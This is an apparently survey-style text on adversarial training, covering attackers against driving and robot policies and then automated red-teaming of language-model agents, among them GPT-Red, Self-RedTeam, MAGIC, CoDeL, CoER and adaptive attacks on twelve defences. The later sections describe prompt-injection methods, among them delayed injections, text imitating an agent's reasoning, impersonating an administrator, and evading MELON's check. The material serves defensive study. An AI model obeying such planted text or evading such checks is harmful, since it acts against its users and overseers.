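Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, places MADRID alongside methods that do train on what a search finds. One of these, MAESTRO, keeps a collection of past opponents and stores high-regret levels separately for each one. Separate storage matters because the hardest opponent on average and the hardest level on average may not form the hardest pair. The thesis also applies the diverse search to prompts for language models and uses the successful prompts to make training data.

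### Plausible attackers in traffic

A driving agent can fail in more ways than a maze agent, and many of those failures are another driver's fault. One early attacker learned to ram its target from behind at high speed, but such crashes reveal little about how well the target drives. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden instead had the attacker drive the lead car on a straight simulated road and gave it more reward the closer the following car came.

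The attacker could use only plausible speeds and accelerations. Two neural networks controlled the following car in separate episodes, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. In 50,000 five-minute episodes against each, the attacker caused 11,227 collisions when the imitation-trained network was driving and 16 when the other was. The imitation-trained network would speed up to close a gap longer than two seconds even when the car in front was braking.

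Earlier tests, in which people defined the lead car's manoeuvres, lasted 10 hours per network, found no collisions and made the imitation-trained network look safer. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attacker had more than 8,000 hours in total. Even in its quickest setting, it needed 245 episodes on average, or about 20 hours, to cause a first crash. Each attacker also learned only one way of causing crashes, which differed between training runs, so testers need several runs. Kuutti and colleagues did not retrain either network on the collisions.

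Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, added the missing training step. CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, starts with nine-second scenes recorded on real roads. It keeps the first second of a scene and uses a traffic-prediction network to propose 32 paths that another car might take next, each with a probability. It compares these paths with the agent's five most recent drives through the scene and picks the path with the highest value of

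$$P(\text{path})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{path})$$

Suppose one path has a 30% probability and would have hit the agent in two of the five drives. It scores about 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A wild swerve that has a 2% probability and would have hit the agent every time scores 0.02, so the program picks the first path. The agent then drives through the altered scene and learns from the result. Generating an attack takes about 3 seconds, compared with two and a half minutes for an earlier method, so it is practical to create new attacks throughout training.

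The researchers trained agents on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others. They compared CAT with training on the recorded traffic alone, training against a simple rule-based attacker, and training on attacks generated once beforehand.

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
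| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacker | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
| Attacks fixed in advance | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes in recorded traffic by about a third while the agents covered almost as much of the route. Agents trained against the rule-based attacker were nearly as safe in adversarial traffic but completed much less of the route. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving learned from unrealistic attacks. Training on fixed attacks reduced crashes only about 40% as much as CAT did, which suggests that agents overfit to these attacks or soon learn to handle them.

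CAT also generated the adversarial traffic for the test, so agents trained with CAT may have had an advantage there. The recorded traffic is a more independent check. Even the best agents crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes, so none was close to being safe enough for real roads.

### Diagnosing a failure before generating scenarios

Two crashes can look identical in the results but have different causes. One car may have detected a hazard too late, while another detected it but wavered between braking and steering. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, try to identify the cause before generating new scenarios.

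For each video frame, SPHINX records which parts of the image influenced the driving policy, how uncertain the policy's decision was and how abruptly the controls changed. A model that handles both images and text examines the most suspicious stretches and describes what went wrong. A language model then writes a new scenario aimed at that weakness. For example, if the car reacted too late to an oncoming vehicle, the new scenario requires the car to brake early for one.

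The program rejects or repairs scenarios that the simulator can't run, that break the laws of physics, or in which other vehicles behave so badly that no driver could avoid a crash. It adds the rest to the policy's original training data, retrains the policy and starts again.

Do and colleagues applied SPHINX and two earlier generators, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, to four driving systems. They measured the share of critical scenes that each system completed without an infraction.

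| Driving system | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

These gains are large, but the test pooled critical scenes from all three generators, so each system was tested partly on the kind of scenes it had trained on. Do and colleagues report no test in ordinary traffic, so the retrained cars may have become slower or more timid there. They also did not compare SPHINX with a version that skips the diagnosis. To check the diagnosis itself, they covered the image regions that SPHINX had highlighted in one 13-frame sequence. This changed the car's steering, while covering the same number of random patches left it almost unchanged.

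### Restarting before the failure

Generating whole scenarios is wasteful if the agent drives well until the last few seconds. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) restarts the agent at the point where things began to go wrong. The driving policy had already trained for 100 billion steps of self-play, in which copies of the same network controlled every simulated car. Most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept yielding to other cars and never reached its goal.

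To find the restart point, CounterPlay looks at the return that the policy's value network predicted over the six seconds or so before the failure. It sets a threshold

$$V_{\text{thr}}=V_{\max}-\rho\,(V_{\max}-V_f)$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest prediction in that period, $V_f$ is the prediction at the moment of failure and $\rho$ is 0.5. It then picks the latest saved state with a prediction at or above the threshold. If the prediction fell from 10 to 2, the threshold is 6, and the car restarts at the last saved moment when its prospects were still at least that good.

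From there, the policy tries the task again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, which it learned during self-play. The program also replays the original style for comparison. It keeps a retry only if the car completes its task and every other vehicle avoids crashing or leaving the road for at least as long as in the replay. The retry must also succeed a second time with different random choices. The policy then learns to imitate the successful retry while driving in its normal style.

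The main test ran each of 1,000 unseen tasks, which involved a lot of interaction between vehicles, in eight kinds of traffic. The car scores zero on a task if it misses its goal or causes a crash, and otherwise up to 100 for comfort and lane keeping. Every retrained policy in the table had 1 billion extra training steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 58.5 |
| More self-play | 58.7 |
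| Restart 0.8 seconds before failure and continue ordinary training | 58.5 |
| CounterPlay without a change of style | 59.8 |
| CounterPlay, restart always 1 second before failure | 62.8 |
| CounterPlay, restart always 3 seconds before failure | 65.2 |
| CounterPlay, restart always 5 seconds before failure | 64.6 |
| CounterPlay, restart chosen from predicted returns | 66.6 |

Restarting before failures did not help by itself, because the policy mostly repeated its mistakes. The policy improved only when it tried something different, and the choice of restart point then added a small further improvement.

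Much of the gain came from driving more assertively. When Wei and colleagues only trained the normal style to imitate the aggressive one, the score rose to 65.4, but the share of tasks with an at-fault collision also rose, from 3.8% to 4.5%. CounterPlay reduced that share to 2.6%, or to 3.1% without the second run to confirm each retry. More self-play reduced it further, to 2.2%, but left most of the timeouts unsolved. The failures came from ordinary self-play rather than from an attacker, so these results do not show how the car would cope with a deliberately hostile driver.

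### Repairing a robot's code

When the policy is a readable program instead of a neural network, an attacker can look for mistakes in the code. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in RALLY, a method described in *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*. A language-model agent called Bob writes a program that controls a robot arm. A second agent, Alice, reads the program and the records of its runs, then proposes a change to the scene that might make the program fail. For example, if the program locates a box only once, at the start, Alice may propose moving the box halfway through. Bob then revises the program.

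Alice's score for a proposal is

$$U=(1-s_0)\,\max(0,\ s_{\text{end}}-s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the program's success rate in the new scene before the repair and $s_{\text{end}}$ is its success rate two rounds later. A scene where success rises from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An impossible scene scores 0, as it does with regret, but RALLY needs no estimate of the best possible result because it measures the improvement directly. The scores guide Alice's later proposals.

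The researchers applied RALLY to four systems that write robot programs. They tested the finished programs on three existing benchmarks that alter object positions, the camera view and other details. Average success rates rose from 47–66% without Alice to 61–83% with it.

Most of Alice's improvement depended on reading the code. In a smaller comparison on 12 tasks, Alice raised the average success rate by 14.8 percentage points with access to the code, but by only 2.5 points with just the records of the runs. Random changes to the scene lowered the success rate by 0.3 points. Choosing random scenes where the program succeeded about half the time, a rule similar to the one behind level replay, was no better. This rule can select only from the scenes that the random generator produces.

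### Forgetting ordinary scenarios

Training on failures can damage skills the agent already has. Gleave and colleagues' runner, for example, learned to beat an attacker but then lost to a normal opponent. Level replay reduces this risk by returning to levels it has not used recently. CAT's agents showed no sign of this damage in recorded traffic.

Wei and colleagues measured forgetting directly. Of the tasks that the original policy had completed in the main test, CounterPlay's policy still completed 95.1%, compared with 96.3% after more self-play. On a second set of tasks chosen at random, the figures were 97.2% and 99.2%. For every 100 tasks in the main test, CounterPlay's policy failed about three that the original had completed, and completed about 14 that the original had failed, mostly by timing out. Developers should still examine the new failures, because failing an easy task may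 be worse than timing out on a hard one.

RALLY prevents many such losses from reaching the final program. A revised program replaces the old one only if it succeeds more often in the new scene and no less often in any original or previously proposed scene. This check protects only the scenes it tests, and the measured success rates depend partly on chance. The check is also easier to apply to code than to a neural network, because a single update to a network can slightly change its behaviour in every scene.

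### Overfitting to the generator

An agent may also learn to handle only the kinds of scenario that its generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested a two-legged walker on rough ground, pits and stumps, which the generator could make, and on stairs, which it could not. ACCEL's agents completed 73% of courses with rough ground, 61% with pits, 44% with stumps and 12% with stairs. This is only rough evidence of the problem, because stairs may simply be harder. ACCEL's training did carry over to some extent, since agents trained by replay without editing completed only 2% of the courses with stairs.

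The best check is a test the generator did not help make. The three benchmarks for RALLY meet this standard reasonably well, since Alice had no access to their scenes, although it could propose some of the same general kinds of changes. Yoo and colleagues also ran programs refined only in simulation on a real robot arm, 20 times in each condition. Without Alice, the robot put a can in a box in 8 of 20 runs, and never succeeded when the researchers hid the can from one of its cameras or moved the box during the run. With Alice, it succeeded 20 times in the original scene, 14 times with the can hidden and 20 times with the moving box.

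## Attackers trained to harden language-model agents, 2022–2026

The attacker in RALLY was a language model that looked for scenes in which a robot's program would fail. Researchers have used language models to test other language models since at least 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. In one version, reinforcement learning trained the first model to write questions that drew such answers, while the chatbot stayed unchanged.

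Attacking an agent that reads email and controls a browser is harder. The attacker usually has to make the agent take one particular action, which may come at the end of a long task, and gets no reward until the agent does so. Since 2025, researchers have trained attackers against such agents and used the resulting attacks to retrain the agents.

### The Atlas loop

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it attacks and retrains the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the loop runs as follows:

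1. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before it submits a final version.
4. OpenAI retrains the agent on attacks that still work and improves the safeguards around it, including monitoring and the safety instructions given to the model.

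The record in step 2 is more useful than a pass or fail result. For example, the attacker can tell whether the agent read the injection and dismissed it or never noticed it, and each failure calls for different changes to the attack. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

The trained attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In response to one new class of attacks, OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users. The company can also imitate attacks it observes in real use and feed them into the loop.

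OpenAI described the retraining process but gave no attack success rates from before and after it, so readers can't tell how much it helped. The company expects that prompt injection, like fraud against people, will probably never be fully solved.

### One model on both sides

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and defender together. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both roles. The attacks are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse.

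The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it to get past the defender. Each side reasons privately before it writes, and the other sees only the final text. A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused. Half the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

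Liu and colleagues proved a result about an idealised version of this game:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A,y_D)\,]$$

Here the attacker's policy $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ writes a response $y_D$. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one. A plain refusal earns exactly 0. The theorem is that if the two policies are in equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

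The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the two policies are in equilibrium but the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward at −1. The defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Self-play can stop well short of it, as the wind-farm controllers and KataGo showed. "Safe" also means only that the reward model scores the response as safe, so the guarantee does not cover prompts that elicit harmful responses the reward model misses. In practice, training also rewards both sides for following a set format and the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request, so the theorem applies only approximately.

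The experiments give better evidence for training both sides. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender and sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% used the same one. The attacker often wrote about disinformation campaigns regardless of the original request. When both sides trained through self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. An attacker can keep reusing a trick that works against a fixed defender, but the trick becomes less effective if the defender is also learning.

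Self-play also improved the defender. On one set of adversarial prompts, it cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-14B from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training the same model on a fixed set of prompts cut it only to 50.5%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained a serious problem, succeeding for 76% of harmful requests before self-play and 66% after.

### The threat model of GPT-Red

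OpenAI applied self-play to agents on a much larger scale. Its attacker, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. According to *GPT-Red*, training the attacker took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

Under the threat model for attacks on agents, GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files. If the defender is searching the web, GPT-Red might replace one search result. If the defender is making slides, GPT-Red might edit a market report the defender has downloaded. It cannot change privileged material, such as the file containing users' standing instructions for the agent. GPT-Red's goals include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

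GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of the part it may attack. It can also test drafts on the defender a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and it often receives the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words. Few outside attackers would get this much feedback, so the threat model favors the attacker in this respect.

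An attacker trained only to win would soon learn to cheat, for instance by changing how the search tool works, which no web page owner could do. The training program therefore inserts each attack at a place chosen in advance. Code checks and language-model judges reject attacks that break rules, such as keeping to a length limit or to the tool's normal output format. If an attack replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts needed to answer the user's question.

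Jailbreaks need different checks. The program rejects a prompt in which the user supplies the harmful material and only asks for a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information. It also rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

Attackers still found loopholes in some of the tasks. In one, the defender had been told not to output symbols, and an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code counted as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases might learn to refuse reasonable requests.

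### Self-play in seven steps

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, a set of starting files and a defender.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually a tool's output, and gives GPT-Red a goal and the background information it needs.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
4. The program checks the attack and the task. An invalid attack earns 0.
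5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For indirect injections, GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender's reward depends on both ignoring the attack and completing the user's task, which discourages it from stopping work whenever it sees something suspicious. Both sides do badly if the attack fails and the defender abandons its task, so the two rewards are not exact opposites.

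For direct injections, the defender has a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and code checks whether the defender broke it. This often makes the game zero-sum. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the response comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it.

OpenAI built most of the training environments from tasks it already used to teach its models ordinary skills. The environments cover web search, email, calendars, coding and operating a computer through screenshots. As the company adds tasks to teach new skills, it can turn them into more environments for practising attack and defence.

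### Why GPT-Red trains against many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then added more defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each defender for its weakness.

To test this, the researchers trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, which suggests the attacker had tailored them to each defender. In Tseng and colleagues' Go experiment, by contrast, all nine attackers used ring attacks. Training against diverse defenders is one way to get more varied attacks, although the attacker's goals and tasks still limit what it can find.

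### Frozen and trained attackers

Training an attacker is expensive, so *GPT-Red* also examines whether a fixed one would do. In a smaller experiment on direct injections, the researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a fixed language model with instructions to attack
- a fixed model that could also test its drafts on the defender
- a model that learned through self-play

The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. During self-play, the attack success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the defender's instructions and only later used more elaborate attacks.

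The researchers also matched saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against almost every defender. This suggests that the two sides were not just cycling through the same strategies and that the attacker, unlike some of the wind-farm attackers, had not forgotten its earlier skills. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it trained on but worse against others. It was also more likely to keep using the same few strategies, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' result.

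Some of the attacker's strength comes from revising its drafts. With the same number of queries to the defender, a fixed attacker that refined one attack step by step succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios recreated from a public prompt injection competition, in which people had attacked agents by planting text in tool outputs. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

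Part of that gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5 without the attack training did about as well as the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red, which could also test drafts, did better still. *GPT-Red* cautions that people may find kinds of attack that the model would miss.

A second test targeted an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system, though the test involved only one agent and three goals.

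The third test used ten tasks in which the attacker had to get a coding agent to leak data. GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red also solved harder ones after GPT-5.5 got stuck. Each attacker ran three times, so the difference is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks to train GPT-5.6 on. To create a demanding test, the researchers ran each attack several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding out of training.

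The table summarises the main results for GPT-5.6.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, and datasets and areas left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Recorded human attacks from the competition | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |

The first row is the best evidence that the training carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks. It also includes the weakest results, with nearly half the tests in the worst category counted as failures. Some of those failures may be grading errors, because the tests' labels and rewards were too noisy for any model to always reach 100%.

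The 0.05% in the last row is one success in 2,000 direct injections, so it is weak evidence about indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August update gave higher attack success rates for tools and external content.

One kind of direct injection imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's text as its own. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this kind of attack, so OpenAI could then include it in training.

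These comparisons don't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with earlier models, not with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and newer models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also trained several earlier models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the steady improvement from one release to the next reflects training against more than one attacker.

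The test result also depends on the choice of attacker. GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5, then used to train and test GPT-5.6. It could adapt its drafts to GPT-5.6 during a test, but its weights had not been trained on attacking that model. As with KataGo, a more demanding test would continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 and measure how far the success rate rises.

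A model can also appear robust because it has become worse at using tools or refuses too much. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that the company checked for refusals of legitimate requests. It gives no scores for either, so readers cannot judge how small a loss the tests would have detected.

*GPT-Red* acknowledges that the attacker has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks. The competition test left out the safeguards that OpenAI's products place around the model, so a real attacker should succeed less often than the test suggests. OpenAI keeps the GPT-Red model internal because a model this good at attacking would be dangerous if others had it.

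### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6 describes a separate search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. OpenAI said it would keep running automated attacks while the model was in use. It also said that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again.

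GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it had mainly strengthened the safeguards around the model against misuse for hacking, partly by using jailbreaks from automated testing, and that for Astra it put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's safety overview says Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 to difficult requests from real use and from human testers, while refusing fewer harmless ones. These statements concern users who ask for harmful help and do not establish whether Astra is better at resisting hostile text planted by someone else.

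OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The same applies to prompt-injection tests.

### MAGIC, CoDeL and CoER

Academic groups have tried other versions of the loop on much smaller open models and published more comparisons that isolate the effect of each part. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains against jailbreaks. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) and *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) train agents against indirect prompt injection. The success rates in the table are the share of test attacks that worked. The tests and starting models differ, so the rates cannot be used to rank the methods.

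| Method | Who is trained | How it searches for attacks | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Attacker and defender, in turn | A trained model rewrites harmful requests | 36.5% | 2.3% |
| CoDeL | Defender only | A fixed model proposes attacks in a tree search | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| CoER | Attacker and defender together, then the defender on examples | A trained model revises its injections during the task | 41.3% | 0.2% |

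### MAGIC and the cost of over-refusal

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues argue that when one model plays both sides, as in Self-RedTeam, the opposing goals produce conflicting updates to the same weights. Their attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, because an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. The two models then take turns training, with one frozen while the other learns.

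Wen and colleagues also prove a somewhat stronger theorem. In an ordinary equilibrium, the defender needs only a good average result on each prompt that the attacker never uses. Suppose it answers one such prompt unsafely 10% of the time, for a reward of −1, and usefully 90% of the time, for 0.5. Its average is 0.35, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt. The stronger theorem requires the defender to give its best response to every prompt, which rules out the occasional unsafe answer. As before, nothing guarantees that training will reach such an equilibrium.

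On the test in the table, attacks succeeded on 25.5% of prompts against a Self-RedTeam model of the same size, compared with 2.3% for MAGIC. However, the classifier that judged this test had also supplied MAGIC's training rewards, while Self-RedTeam had trained with a different one. In a test with an independent judge, one automated attack method succeeded 31.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against MAGIC. This smaller gap is probably a fairer estimate of MAGIC's advantage.

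Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that was frozen after its initial training. In one test, 12.7% of jailbreaks worked on this defender, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC, which keeps training the attacker. But the frozen-attacker defender answered only 81.2% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 94.5% for MAGIC, and was worse at following ordinary instructions. The main benefit of training both sides here was that the defender told harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, which the attack success rate alone would not have shown.

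### CoDeL and delayed attacks

CoDeL searches for injections that take effect slowly. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the agent would take several reasonable steps before doing anything harmful, while keeping the attacker's goal and the location of the injection the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against one existing defence and from 6.2% to 20.8% against another. These defences had apparently learned to recognise blunt instructions that interrupt a task.

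For each task, CoDeL builds a tree of choices: when to inject, what method to use and what to write. A fixed language model suggests new branches. The program follows the branch $v$ with the highest score

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ is the number of attacks tried on that branch and $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ is the number that worked. $\tilde\Lambda_v$ is the average delay between the injection and the agent's first harmful step, on a scale from 0 to 1. $N_u$ counts the attacks tried at the point where the branch begins, and $C$ sets how strongly the search favours branches it has seldom tried.

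If half the attacks on one branch work, with an average delay of 0.6, the first term is 0.3. If 80% work on another branch, with an average delay of 0.2, the term is 0.16. The search therefore selects the first branch unless it has already explored that branch much more than the second. As the defender learns to resist attacks on a branch, their success rate falls and the search moves to other branches.

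The defender's reward has separate parts for safety and progress. A step that rejects the attack earns 2 points, and one that carries it out loses 8. A step that advances the user's task earns 1.2, and a wasted one loses 2.5. A step that rejects the attack but is otherwise wasted therefore scores −0.5, while one that rejects it and advances the task scores 3.2.

On the benchmark in the table, the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 43.2% to 83.1%. The share of tasks it completed when not attacked also rose, from 63.2% to 77.9%. With a different starting model, fewer attacks succeeded against three other defences than against CoDeL, but the agent completed fewer tasks under attack with each of them, and with one it completed none.

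Yang and colleagues also froze each side in turn. With the defender frozen, the search raised the attacks' success rate from 27.3% to 66.2%, but only to 51.0% if it ignored the delay. With the attacks frozen, the defender learned to resist them within a few rounds, and their success rate eventually fell to zero. In the main test, however, 9.7% of attacks worked on a defender trained against frozen attacks, compared with 4.2% for one trained against changing attacks. Attacks that adapted to the defence also did better against full CoDeL, succeeding in 8.1% of cases on one benchmark and 12.4% on another.

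Varying the attacks can therefore help even when the attacker's weights stay fixed. CoDeL varies its attacks through search and the language model that proposes the branches, without training a second model.

### CoER and learning from safe examples

In CoER, the attacker can plant several injections during one task. If the agent ignores the first, the attacker sees what the agent did and adjusts the next. The agent earns 1 point for completing the task safely, loses 0.2 if it resists the attack but fails the task, and loses 1 if the attack works, even if it also completes the task. The attacker and the agent train against current and past versions of each other. This is similar to Synthetic Self Play on the wind farm, except that only the controller faced past opponents there.

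Reinforcement learning reduced the attack success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%. In a further stage, Zhang and colleagues had stronger language models perform similar tasks while the trained attackers tried to mislead them, then trained the defender to imitate the runs in which these models stayed safe and finished the task. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%, and the share of attacked tasks completed safely rose from 54.8% to 76.2%.

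The stronger models were already very hard to attack, so imitation alone might explain the result. To check this, the researchers varied the defender's starting point and the attacks present when they collected the examples, while keeping the number of examples and the amount of training the same. The table gives the attack success rate for each combination.

| Defender before imitation | Examples collected under fixed attacks | Examples collected under trained attackers |
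|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, but it worked better when the defender had already trained against a learning attacker and when trained attackers had made the examples harder. The attackers were still useful after self-play ended because they helped produce examples of how to handle difficult attacks.

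The researchers then froze the final defender and continued to train an attacker against it. At its peak, the attacker succeeded in 0.59% of the cases in which its injection reached the agent. KataGo failed this kind of test. The result is encouraging, although the new attacker started from one used in the original training, and both sides came from the same 9-billion-parameter model.

On a separate benchmark, attacks written by GPT-5.4 succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% after reinforcement learning and 14.1% after imitation. Imitation barely changed the success rate, though the agent completed more tasks safely. CoER's 0.2% attack success rate therefore depends heavily on facing an attacker similar to those it trained against. Zhang and colleagues suggest using more varied attackers, since a model from another family might expose weaknesses that CoER's own attackers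 miss.

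## Measuring a gain in robustness, 2025–2026

CoER's training seemed to work far better when its own attackers tested the agent than when GPT-5.4 did. A before-and-after score may not show which attacker was used, how many tries it had, or what the agent has become worse at.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested with fixed lists of known attacks or weak, general-purpose attack programs.

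The automated attacks of Nasr and colleagues all repeat one cycle. A program proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to propose more. In one version, reinforcement learning updates the language model that writes the texts. In another, a genetic search, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising texts. For each defence, the researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to work. They also checked the successes by hand, in case an attack had only fooled the scoring program.

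| Defence | How it works | Test cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model against injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model against injections | 96% |
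| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter out suspicious text | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | 100% |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 95% |

Some of these changes are very large. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the built-in fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Prompt Sandwiching is meant to keep the model focused on the user's request, but one successful attack described the harmful steps as necessary before the agent could fulfil that request.

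Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of hostile text. A search for attacks succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about this check. With a full description of MELON, the search soon produced attacks that told the agent to ignore the hostile instructions if it was only summarising, which raised the success rate to 95%.

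The rest of the increase is harder to interpret. A fixed attack usually gets one try at each case, while a search gets many, so the extra tries account for some of the difference. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computation, since they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation it would take to break. A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still stop careless attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters for that limited purpose.

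One proposal is to test a defence as security engineers do, by assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. A defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day, or as robust if any single adaptive attack defeats it.

Nasr and colleagues want people to attack each defence too. In their contest, which had more than 500 participants, people together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the genetic search broke 69% of them. That result compares hundreds of people with one program, and a stronger program can do better than people, as GPT-Red did in OpenAI's later test.

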